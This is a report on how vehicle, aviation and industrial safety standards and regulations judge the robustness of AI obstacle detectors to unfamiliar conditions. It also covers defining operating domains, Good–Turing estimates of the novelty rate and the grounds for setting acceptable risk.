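Nobody can measure the size of Area 3 directly. A search that stops finding new scenarios may have found nearly all of them, or it may be covering the same streets repeatedly. Area 3 can also grow without any change to the car, as it probably did when electric scooters appeared on city roads. The standard therefore requires developers to keep watching for new hazards after release.

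### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO 21448 covers both hand-written software and trained networks but gives little detail on managing training data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, was meant to fill that gap for road vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that ISO must convert or withdraw within six years, and it too is voluntary.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the whole vehicle, specify datasets to match, and build an argument that the remaining errors are acceptable. For the obstacle detector, "do not hit obstacles" might become a maximum miss rate for each combination of object size, distance and lighting, with a minimum number of images for each. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set those rates. The requirements also cover only the properties that someone thought to include. If they leave out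 thickness, a detector could meet all of them and still miss chains.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition dates from March 2023. The developer writes a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and an independent assessor checks it. Much of the standard consists of prompts, which are topics that the safety case must address or the developer must justify leaving out. Some prompts concern gaps in the developer's knowledge, including how the developer will notice after launch that an assumption was wrong.

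A safety case for the detector might claim that the car slows for any object it cannot classify. The evidence could be track tests with strange objects and a count of how often cars in service slow down for this reason. UL 4600 does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable level of risk. One assessor can reject the claim because the track tests used only six objects, but another might find six enough.

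### The UN regulation on automated driving

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The forum voted on the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, they become a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, which include EU members, Japan and South Korea, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, China and Canada, the text is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into law.

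CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. If the official is right, no vehicle can yet hold an approval under the rules.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers whose software performs the whole driving task within a stated operating domain. It includes systems that hand control back to a driver when the motorway ends, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control. A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and a way to monitor vehicles in service. The drafts rely on these more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a co-chair of the drafting group in a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. The duties extend to suppliers, according to Bennett Jones' *First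 Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, so a company that sells the detector to a carmaker would have to supply evidence too.

Regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, as Inside Global Tech puts it. A chain across a driveway is clearly foreseeable, so an auditor can object to an analysis that omits it. Whether the worker with the mirror is foreseeable is more debatable. The manufacturer still has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, which in principle covers conditions that nobody foresaw. In practice, an auditor can compare the manufacturer's list of scenarios with other lists, but has no set method for judging how the detector will handle something missing from all of them.

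### A competent and careful driver

According to Gardner, the regulation's overall standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard works fairly well for judging single events. NHTSA, for example, needed no statistics when it wrote that Waymo's cars had hit objects a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

The standard is harder to apply before launch. A drafting proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, without presuming that any one approach is better. The wider guidance was still in draft in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a plan to submit a revised version that September.

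A manufacturer could compare its cars with human drivers by crash rate or by behaviour, and with novel objects the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety standard for Great Britain, cites research by Waymo in which its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The research runs to January 2025, so it overlaps with the two years in which the cars were hitting chains and gates. The cars were therefore much safer than people by crash rate, even though they handled this one type of obstacle worse than a competent driver would.

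The British draft relies on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, on the assumption that vehicles that behave well will also be safer overall. When officials asked what makes a driver better than careful and competent, one answer was adaptability to unexpected circumstances. An assessor who took that view could treat good handling of novelty as exceeding the required standard, which would defeat much of the standard's purpose.

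Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the human benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. Because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the organisation also wanted independent assessment to keep the safety case from becoming a "documentation exercise". In its survey of 2,130 US adults, 59 per cent strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars.

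A vision test would assess the obstacle detector directly and give every manufacturer the same test to pass. But developers would soon train on the objects in it, so it would be a poor measure of how the detector handles unfamiliar ones unless the regulator kept changing the objects in secret. This is a reasonable argument for the UN's approach, but it leaves the objection that, without some common measure, the manufacturer largely chooses how to define success.

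The European Union has come slightly closer to setting a numerical limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles there. Its original text gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, and lets manufacturers use other measures if they can justify them.

### Learning assurance in European aviation

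Aviation authorities normally check each step of a system's development as well as its performance. A trained network doesn't have the chain of requirements leading down to the code that they would normally check. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed replacing that chain with learning assurance, a controlled process that runs from requirements to data to a trained model.

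An applicant who wants to use the obstacle detector for landings starts by defining the network's operating domain. The definition might list altitudes, approach angles, light levels, weather and types of runway, with a range for each. The rest of the process depends on this list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) reports that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the domain, and so proposes a method.

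The data must then be complete and representative. Complete data covers the whole domain, including rare combinations of conditions. Representative data has the same mix of conditions as real operations. These aims conflict because representative data contains few examples of rare conditions. If one landing in 100 takes place in fog, a representative set of 10,000 images has about 100 foggy ones, or five for each of 20 runway types if they are spread evenly. The applicant probably needs extra foggy images for training and a separate, representative set for measuring performance.

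Next, the applicant has to quantify how well the network generalises, meaning how much worse it might do on new images than on those in the evidence. One of the simplest bounds applies to a finished network and a set of n independent test images. If the network misses obstacles in a fraction p̂ of them, then with confidence 1 − δ its true miss rate is at most

p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 images, a measured miss rate of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the true miss rate is about 2.5 per cent. This guarantee holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as those the detector will process in service. It covers new pictures of familiar situations, but not kinds of object absent from the test distribution. The limit is also far above one in a billion, and combining successive frames helps less than one might hope because they are nearly identical.

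Finally, the system has to monitor whether it is still inside the operating domain. A monitor can raise an alarm when the light level drops below the stated range. If a paraglider appears on a clear afternoon, every listed parameter stays within its range, so the monitor would not raise an alarm unless it also checked for unfamiliar inputs.

### What aviation authorities admit so far

EASA's 2025 rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn this approach into detailed specifications. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A detector that highlights an obstacle on the pilot's display fits Level 1. A drone that lands unsupervised, relying only on the detector, belongs to the more autonomous Level 3, which the proposal doesn't cover. EASA planned a second proposal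 in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until EASA adopts it.

Industry is writing a standard to go with such rules. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards for AI. Its main product will be one standard with two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists the document as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026.

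The first issue focuses on models trained on labelled examples before deployment and excludes systems that keep learning in flight. It should therefore suit an obstacle detector with fixed weights, although an applicant who relies on a draft takes the risk that the final text will differ.

The FAA's roadmap is a plan and creates no requirements. The agency intends to start with uses where a failure would do little harm, extend AI to more serious functions as it gains experience, and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap distinguishes AI that is fixed after training from AI that keeps learning. As with the committee's scope, the practical effect is that only the fixed kind has a plausible route to approval. The roadmap gives no figure for performance in unfamiliar conditions. For an applicant with a detector today, it mostly indicates which projects the FAA is likely to consider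 first.

These limits on scope may protect the public from novelty more than any technical clause does. If a pilot can see the runway and overrule the detector, a missed paraglider is less likely to cause an accident. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic", which suggests that regulators will keep people in that role for some time. But the pilot has to keep looking out of the window, and may look less often after seeing the detector work for 1,000 landings.

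### IEC 61508 and industrial machines

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 2 allows a function in continuous use one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours. Makers of driverless forklifts commonly use laser scanners rated at SIL 2 to detect people, so a camera-based detector that replaced the scanner would have to meet the same level.

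The SIL figures cover random hardware failures, such as a camera chip that burns out, and do not measure robustness to novelty. They exclude cases where the chip works but the network fails to recognise the worker behind the mirror. For software, the standard lists development techniques suited to each level. The second edition, from 2010, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and contains little else about AI. A third edition has been in preparation for years, so an assessor should check whether it has replaced the 2010 text.

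A newer companion document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and techniques for achieving them. Engineers cannot do this for Class III. A neural obstacle detector would most likely belong to Class II, with robustness as one of the properties its developer must show. As a technical report, the document offers guidance but sets no requirements. A multi-part follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to supply them.

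The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) takes machinery out of most of the AI Act, the EU's general AI law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The attraction for manufacturers is that they should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes.

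### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which can be achieved partly through backup plans. A recital, which explains the law without adding duties, also mentions "unexpected situations". The article sets no minimum score for accuracy or resilience, and it does not require providers to state performance on unfamiliar inputs separately.

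The 2026 regulation postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that remain fully under the Act, such as lifts and medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Most of the vehicles discussed here will not come under Article 15 directly, because road vehicles and aircraft, like machinery, are on a list of products to which only a few articles of the Act apply. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it has to take the high-risk requirements into account, so EASA designed its proposal around them. Article 15 would not apply directly to the obstacle detector in a car, but it would if a road authority mounted the same network in a tunnel to spot stranded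 cars and close the lane, because Annex III covers safety components for managing road traffic.

### Numbers, processes and arguments

The civil rules contain three methods for deciding whether a system is safe enough, and several rules combine them. IEC 61508 sets numerical failure targets. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's learning assurance prescribe a process. UL 4600 and the UN regulation depend on an argument that an assessor judges.

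| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it would require of the obstacle detector | How much robustness to unseen conditions is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary; 2022 edition | A search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Developer sets the target |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary and provisional | Error limits and data requirements derived from the vehicle's safety requirements | Developer argues that remaining errors are acceptable |
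| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A safety case that addresses gaps in knowledge | Independent assessor judges the argument |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted; expected to take effect in January 2027 | Evidence on all reasonably foreseeable scenarios | Authority judges against a competent and careful driver |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | In force in the EU | A risk limit for the whole vehicle | Indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours, with no separate share for novelty |
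| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Complete and representative data, generalisation bounds, domain monitoring | No general figure |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | A controlled process for data and training | Not settled until publication |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Nothing binding | No figure |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary in itself | A hardware failure rate to match its SIL, and suitable software techniques | No figure; the SIL rates concern hardware |
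| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Stated accuracy and resilience, if the detector is in scope | "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" |

A numerical limit on the failure rate is hard to evade by argument, and it lets a regulator compare two products. But an assessor can only check a failure rate by counting failures or reasoning from known causes, and novel conditions make both difficult.

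A process is easier to check, because the assessor can see whether the applicant defined the domain, balanced the data and calculated the bound. These checks catch common mistakes, such as having no images of fog at dusk. But they only provide evidence that the team worked carefully, and a careful team can still overlook something unusual, such as a paraglider.

Safety arguments are the most flexible approach and probably the best suited to novelty, because an assessor can ask what the car does when its detector reports something it cannot identify, and refuse approval until the answer is convincing. The result depends on the assessor's skill and independence, so the dispute over who reviews American safety cases matters for safety as well as procedure.

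Even if a manufacturer adopts a numerical limit on deaths, none of the rules in the table specifies how much of that limit can be allotted to unfamiliar obstacles. Suppose one manufacturer accepts the European figure of one death per 10 million hours and allots a fifth of it to unfamiliar obstacles, which allows one such death per 50 million hours. A competitor allots half because its cars rarely hit anything familiar. Both could stay within the total, but the competitor's cars could cause two and a half times as many of these deaths per hour.

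## Defining the operating domain and estimating what it leaves out

Nearly every rule described so far relies on a written operating domain but leaves the developer to define it. Road vehicle standards, including ISO 21448, call it the operational design domain. Until the domain is written down, nobody can say which of its conditions the tests covered or which conditions the system should refuse to operate in.

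### Building a domain from attributes

A domain is a list of attributes, such as rainfall or road surface, with the values each may take. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the domain mathematically as a set, with the conditions at one place and moment as one element.

Developers can use published taxonomies to decide which attributes to include. OpenODD, from the standards association ASAM, has three top-level categories, which *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) lists as scenery, environment and dynamic objects. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a merged taxonomy that adds digital infrastructure and the vehicle's capabilities. It also describes an "operational envelope" for ships, which includes what the human operators and the fallbacks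 can do. Including this information is also useful for any vehicle with a remote operator, because someone watching one truck can handle conditions that someone watching ten could not. These civil taxonomies have no category for an enemy, so a military developer has to add one.

The table sketches a domain for an uncrewed truck that carries supplies from a depot to a forward base.

| Attribute | Settings inside the domain | Outside the domain | What could reveal an exit |
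|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Paved road, gravel road, firm track, shallow ford | Deep mud, water above 0.5 m | Wheel slip for mud; no direct measure of the water depth ahead |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, light snow | Ice, dust storm | Cameras for dust; for ice, often only a skid |
| Light | Day, low sun, dusk, night with headlights | Night without headlights | Light sensor |
| Traffic | None, convoy vehicles, civilian vehicles, people and animals | Dense crowds | Object detector, if it recognises the people |
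| Threats | None, jammed satellite navigation, obstacles placed on purpose | Mines, direct fire | Intelligence reports; little on the truck itself |
| Communications | Full link, delayed link, no link for up to 2 minutes | Longer loss of link | Timer |

The developer also has to decide how to treat conditions missing from the table. OpenODD allows a restrictive definition, which excludes any condition it does not specify, or a permissive one, which includes it. If volcanic ash falls on the route and the table does not list ash, a restrictive definition puts the truck outside its domain, while a permissive one keeps it inside and leaves the developer responsible for how it behaves. The restrictive definition is the safer default in principle, but it protects people only if the truck or its operator notices the ash.

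Even this short table produces 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 combinations. Testing each one for an hour would take 96 days of continuous driving. The real number is larger, because convoy vehicles, civilians and animals can all be on the road together, and because "weather" covers many attributes. The Department of Defense guidebook lists ten, including humidity, wind, sun angle and visibility, and puts the total for an autonomous system at billions to trillions of combinations. With five settings per attribute, 13 attributes are enough to pass a billion and 18 to pass a trillion.

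Some combinations of attributes are impossible, which slightly reduces the number to consider. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship whose domain is defined by the density of each of two types of vessel (none, low or high) and the shortest time to collision (short or long). These three attributes give 18 combinations, but two of them describe an empty sea, where time to collision is undefined.

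### Finding the attributes that nobody listed

Counting combinations of the conditions in an operating domain table does not help if the table omits a condition. Hazard analysis can find omitted conditions, but failure mode and effects analysis tends to miss them because it focuses on how parts fail, and a truck can drive into a river with every part working.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for hazards in how a system is controlled. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as the truck crushing someone. They then diagram who or what controls the truck: a dispatcher sets the route, a remote operator can stop it, software steers and brakes, and sensors send information back. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, or hold it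 for the wrong length of time. Then they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

A command to cross a ford is dangerous if the water is too deep. The software might still give it if its depth figure comes from last week's survey and rain has since fallen in the hills. The table has no row for rain upstream or for the age of the survey, so the analysts add both. A remote operator's command to stop is dangerous if it arrives late. At 40 km/h, the vehicle travels 22 metres during a two-second delay, so "delayed link" needs a limit in seconds. A command to brake for a pedestrian may never come if dust from the truck in front hides the person. This dust is easy to leave out of a domain because it comes from the convoy, not the weather.

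The guidebook lists STPA among its methods for improving test coverage, but the results depend on the diagram. If the analysts forget that villagers sometimes move the road markers, they will not ask about villagers. A checklist from another source gives some protection against such omissions. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports one with five groups of triggering conditions: the environment, infrastructure, communications and interference, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour.

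Recorded drives provide another check. The method in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) finds combinations of features that never occur in the recordings, such as fog at a ford, but it can only look for features that someone has defined. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) measures how well driving data cover the details of a domain. It leaves the question of whether the data are complete to future research.

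One partial answer uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a child must buy to complete a set of cards. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies it to motorway scenarios to estimate how much data is needed to include every category above a given frequency, with a chosen level of confidence. A type that makes up one encounter in 10,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 encounters. For all of 100 such types to appear with the same confidence takes about 76,000 encounters. The weakness is that types below the chosen frequency can add up. If 10,000 types each make up one encounter in a million, together they account for 1 per cent of everything the truck meets.

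### The Good–Turing estimate

The more useful quantity is the combined probability of all the types that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) recounts that Turing had a simple demonstration of why the method works, but Good later forgot the details.

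A simple justification is available anyway. Suppose the truck's trial log contains 10,000 encounters, which analysts have sorted into 300 types, and 40 of those types appear exactly once. Remove one encounter from the log and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. If it does not, that encounter would have been a surprise had it come last. This happens only for the 40 encounters whose type appears once. So if the order of encounters is a matter of chance, the probability that the next one is of an unseen type is about

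40 / 10,000 = 0.4 per cent.

The algebra gives the same result. A type with probability p is still unseen after n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected unseen share. The same type appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same expression. Summing over all types shows that the number of singletons divided by n slightly overestimates the unseen share on average. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove that this average overestimate is never more than 1/n, or 0.01 per cent here.

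If the truck has 50 encounters per trip, it will meet an unseen type on nearly one trip in five. This is the novelty rate, a required input to a risk budget.

The uncertainty depends on how much the analyst is willing to assume. Chang and colleagues give an interval based on a large-sample approximation, which also uses the number of types that appear exactly twice. If there are 20 of those, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.22 to 0.58 per cent. Bubeck and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any distribution of types. With confidence 1 − δ, the unseen share is at most

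(singletons / n) + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n).

For the truck, this limit is about 5.5 per cent, nearly all of it margin. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 26 million encounters. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) contains a tighter limit that uses the number of types in the log and applies when encounters arrive at random times. With 300 types, the tighter limit is about 1.5 per cent.

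In simulations, Chang and colleagues found that approximate intervals usually performed well, while intervals with limits like the 5.5 per cent one were much wider than necessary. An upper figure of 0.58 per cent is reasonable for planning more trials, but 1.5 per cent is easier to defend for a decision that could lead to deaths.

### What the estimate assumes

All these figures assume that the next encounter will occur under the same conditions as the last 10,000, and that encounters are independent. Real encounters come in clusters. A truck that passes a village on market day may meet a dozen unfamiliar things in an hour and then none for a month. Chang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they randomly split one person's tweets into two parts and used one part to predict how many unseen words the other would contain. The prediction was too low. They suggest that some topics appear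 in a single tweet and then vanish, although the approximation behind the prediction interval may also have contributed to the error.

Test teams can break the assumption themselves. *STADS* (2018), which applies the estimate to automated software testing, notes that the probability of each type should not change much during the campaign, and examines the bias when a tool steers towards inputs that look promising. A driving team that seeks out odd junctions steers its testing in the same way. Its estimate of 0.4 per cent then applies to the test campaign, and the figure for the supply route could be higher or lower.

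Analysts must also agree on how to sort encounters into types. If they use six broad types, such as "vehicle" and "person", no type will appear only once and the estimate will be zero. If they record every colour, distance and angle, nearly every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100 per cent. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), using data from wearable motion sensors. They divided the same recordings into 14, then 44, then 78 states, and the share of data in thinly covered states rose each time. When they divided another dataset even more finely, about 95 per cent of the data fell in states with fewer than five samples. They calculated these shares from recorded frequencies, which give unrecorded states a probability of zero, so the true shares are probably higher.

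A sensible rule is to put two encounters in the same type only if good behaviour in one is evidence of good behaviour in the other. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example that shows why matching the objects in two scenes is not enough. In one scene, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and in the other, a construction worker holds up a stop sign on a loose pole. Both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, but a car should stop at the fixed sign and then drive on when the way is clear, whereas at the worker's sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Analysts should fix the rule before they count, because otherwise they could merge types seen only once until the estimate looks acceptable.

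Where encounters do not fall into distinct types, a measure of distance can replace the types. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to the probability that the next encounter is far from everything in the log. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) proves sharp error limits for a related problem, but these cover encounters similar to types already in the log, not the unseen share. In either case, someone still has to choose the distance that counts as far.

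### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that a novelty rate of 0.4 per cent may barely fall even if developers keep driving and fix whatever turns up. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. In another world there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals about 1 per cent of them. Even if every fix works, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

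Nobody could tell these worlds apart from the rate of surprises at the start of testing, but a developer can do so at the end using the Good–Turing estimate. Both test logs would contain about 1,000 surprises. Almost none would be singletons in the world with 100 kinds, but about 990 would be in the world with 100,000. In that second world, the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be about 99 per cent. A developer can therefore check whether the tail is heavy, and a regulator could ask to see the counts.

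Real types vary in how likely they are. Under a common model of heavy tails, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* shows that the number of types in the log grows in proportion to n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1, and the unseen share shrinks in proportion to n^(α−1). The number of singletons divided by the number of types gives an estimate of α. For the truck, this is 40/300, or 0.13, and ten times as much driving would cut the unseen share from 0.4 to about 0.05 per cent. A second truck with the same unseen share and the same 40 singletons, but only 50 types, would have an α of about 0.8. Ten times the driving would leave its unseen share at 0.25 per cent, and halving the share would take 32 times the data, so collecting more data is a practical solution only for the first truck.

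*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that when the tail is heavy, finding enough unknown hazards may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known hazards supports deployment. In his more recent essay, Koopman adds that fixes may not work, citing a March 2026 *Wired* report on a school district that tried to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He also notes that larger fleets encounter more of the tail. At one surprise per million miles, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month will have ten a month.

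### Narrowing the domain

The best reply is that developers can restrict the system to a simpler operating domain. Pal and colleagues suggest addressing thin coverage by collecting more data or reducing the number of distinct states. Koopman also allows for this approach. He argues that robotaxis still need remote human assistants, except within "highly constrained operational limits."

A team can use the trial log to estimate how much a restriction would help. Suppose 7,000 of the truck's 10,000 encounters took place in daylight on paved or gravel roads, and only 7 of the 40 singletons were among them. Limiting the truck to those conditions would cut the novelty rate from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent. The other 3,000 encounters, with 33 singletons, have a rate of 1.1 per cent. A team that picks its restriction after studying the log will probably underestimate the novelty rate, so it should check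 the lower rate on fresh drives.

Narrowing the operating domain works best where the operator controls what enters, as in a mine or a fenced airfield. A lower speed limit lets an autonomous truck stop for most of the unfamiliar things it meets, though it meets just as many. On a public road, a restriction can keep the truck out of fog but can't stop an escaped horse from wandering into its path on a clear day. Restrictions help even less against an enemy, who can learn from them what the truck can't handle. A narrow domain also has more boundaries that the truck can cross by accident, and it may make the truck too limited to be worth buying, as with a supply truck that has to stop at dusk.

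### Exits that the system does not notice

A human driver who turns into a flooded street knows that the situation has changed. Koopman (2024) observes that, without a human driver, nobody is there to enforce the operational limits. As the last column of the truck's table shows, a timer detects a lost link, but the truck has no reliable way to tell that the ford ahead has risen or that someone has mined the track. For rows like these, the dispatcher or an intelligence officer has to monitor the limit, and the domain definition should name that person. Detectors on the vehicle, discussed later, can do only part of this monitoring.

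Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be unable to detect that it has left its domain. Their method updates a model of how a ship moves between situations and steers the ship away from the worst ones. In simulations with random disturbances, it met the safety requirements in 14 of 20 variants, while a fixed controller failed in all 20. The requirements were lenient, since a controller passed if the chance of a near-catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations was below 95 per cent. The method also depends on the ship detecting and classifying nearby vessels correctly. If it missed one, it would place itself in the wrong cell of the grid, perhaps the one for an empty sea.

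### Missions that change after fielding

Road standards distinguish the conditions in which a vehicle can operate from its target operational domain, where it will actually operate. The two may match at approval and later diverge because people find new uses for equipment that works. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which engineers designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it.

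The aircrews adapted the bomb's use themselves and could judge from each attempt whether it was working. An autonomous system has no crew to do this, so according to the guidebook, most of the burden of proof will likely fall on testers. Its hypothetical examples are a surveillance aircraft that depends on GPS and moves from a minor conflict to one where the enemy jams GPS, and a ground vehicle built for well-marked American roads that is sent to Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. The guidebook also warns that commanders may make the opposite mistake and leave a system in the depot when it could have handled the new task.

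Changing the mission also changes the novelty rate, even if the truck and the route stay the same. Suppose the army wants the supply truck to collect wounded soldiers at night. Only 200 of the 10,000 trial encounters were at night, and 9 of those were singletons. The estimate for the new mission is therefore 4.5 per cent, more than ten times the original figure. With so few encounters, the limit that holds for any distribution rises to about 40 per cent.

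## Deciding how much robustness to demand

Once developers have estimated the novelty rate, someone has to decide how often the system may fail in novel conditions and justify that figure to the people at risk. Civil regulators rely on four main grounds: an absolute limit on failures, risk reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, performance at least as good as a competent human's, and a net reduction in harm. Weapons must also pass a legal test. These grounds can lead to different decisions about the same vehicle, and most of them work less well in unfamiliar conditions.

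### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The best-known absolute target, which limits each type of catastrophic system failure to one in a billion flight hours, comes from Concorde. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, recounts how British regulators derived it. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them. Systems should therefore cause no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways. They divided the limit equally among these, which gave one in a billion hours for each.

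The figure therefore rests on a rough estimate and a round number. The FAA keeps it because aircraft certified under it have been acceptably safe in service. Less severe failures may occur more often, up to about once in 10 million hours if a few people could die and once in 100,000 hours if the likely result is distress or minor injury.

The figure does not transfer easily to novelty, because the FAA means it only for "statistically controllable" hazards, such as a pump that wears out at a known rate. The agency classes mistakes in requirements and design as errors rather than failures, and relies on disciplined development to catch them. If a landing drone fails to detect a paraglider because its training data contained none, that is closer to a design error, which a component failure rate does not measure.

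Two other rules in the same guidance are more useful. The first requires designers to assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. For the drone, this would mean a second safeguard that prevents a collision when the detector misses something. The other rule covers environmental conditions. The FAA lists accepted probabilities for some of these, such as one in 100,000 flight hours for a gust at the design limit. It has no accepted data for others, including icing worse than the aircraft's certification covers, and an applicant who wants to use a probability below 1 for them must justify it. Applied to novelty, this rule means the safety analysis has to assume that every flight meets a novel condition unless the developer can defend a lower estimate.

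### As far as is reasonably practicable

In Britain, by contrast, the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors that an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This legal test comes from a 1949 court case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road.

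Suppose a better sensor for a fleet of driverless forklifts costs £2 million and should prevent half a death, on average, over the fleet's life. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor's benefit is £1 million, half its cost. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but twice the benefit would be hard to call gross, so the operator should probably buy the sensor. If the sensor would prevent only a hundredth of a death, it would cost 100 times the benefit, and the operator could reasonably refuse. In either case, the decision does not depend on whether the operator can afford the sensor.

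This ground suits a fast-moving technology because the standard rises as better detectors become cheaper. Its weakness is that HSE expects operators to consider only reasonably foreseeable hazards, which, read literally, excludes much of what is novel. But an operator can foresee that strange objects will turn up in a warehouse without foreseeing each one, and can weigh general precautions against that hazard, such as a lower speed or a bumper that stops the forklift on contact. The harder problem is that the estimate of half a death depends on a novelty rate the operator may not know well.

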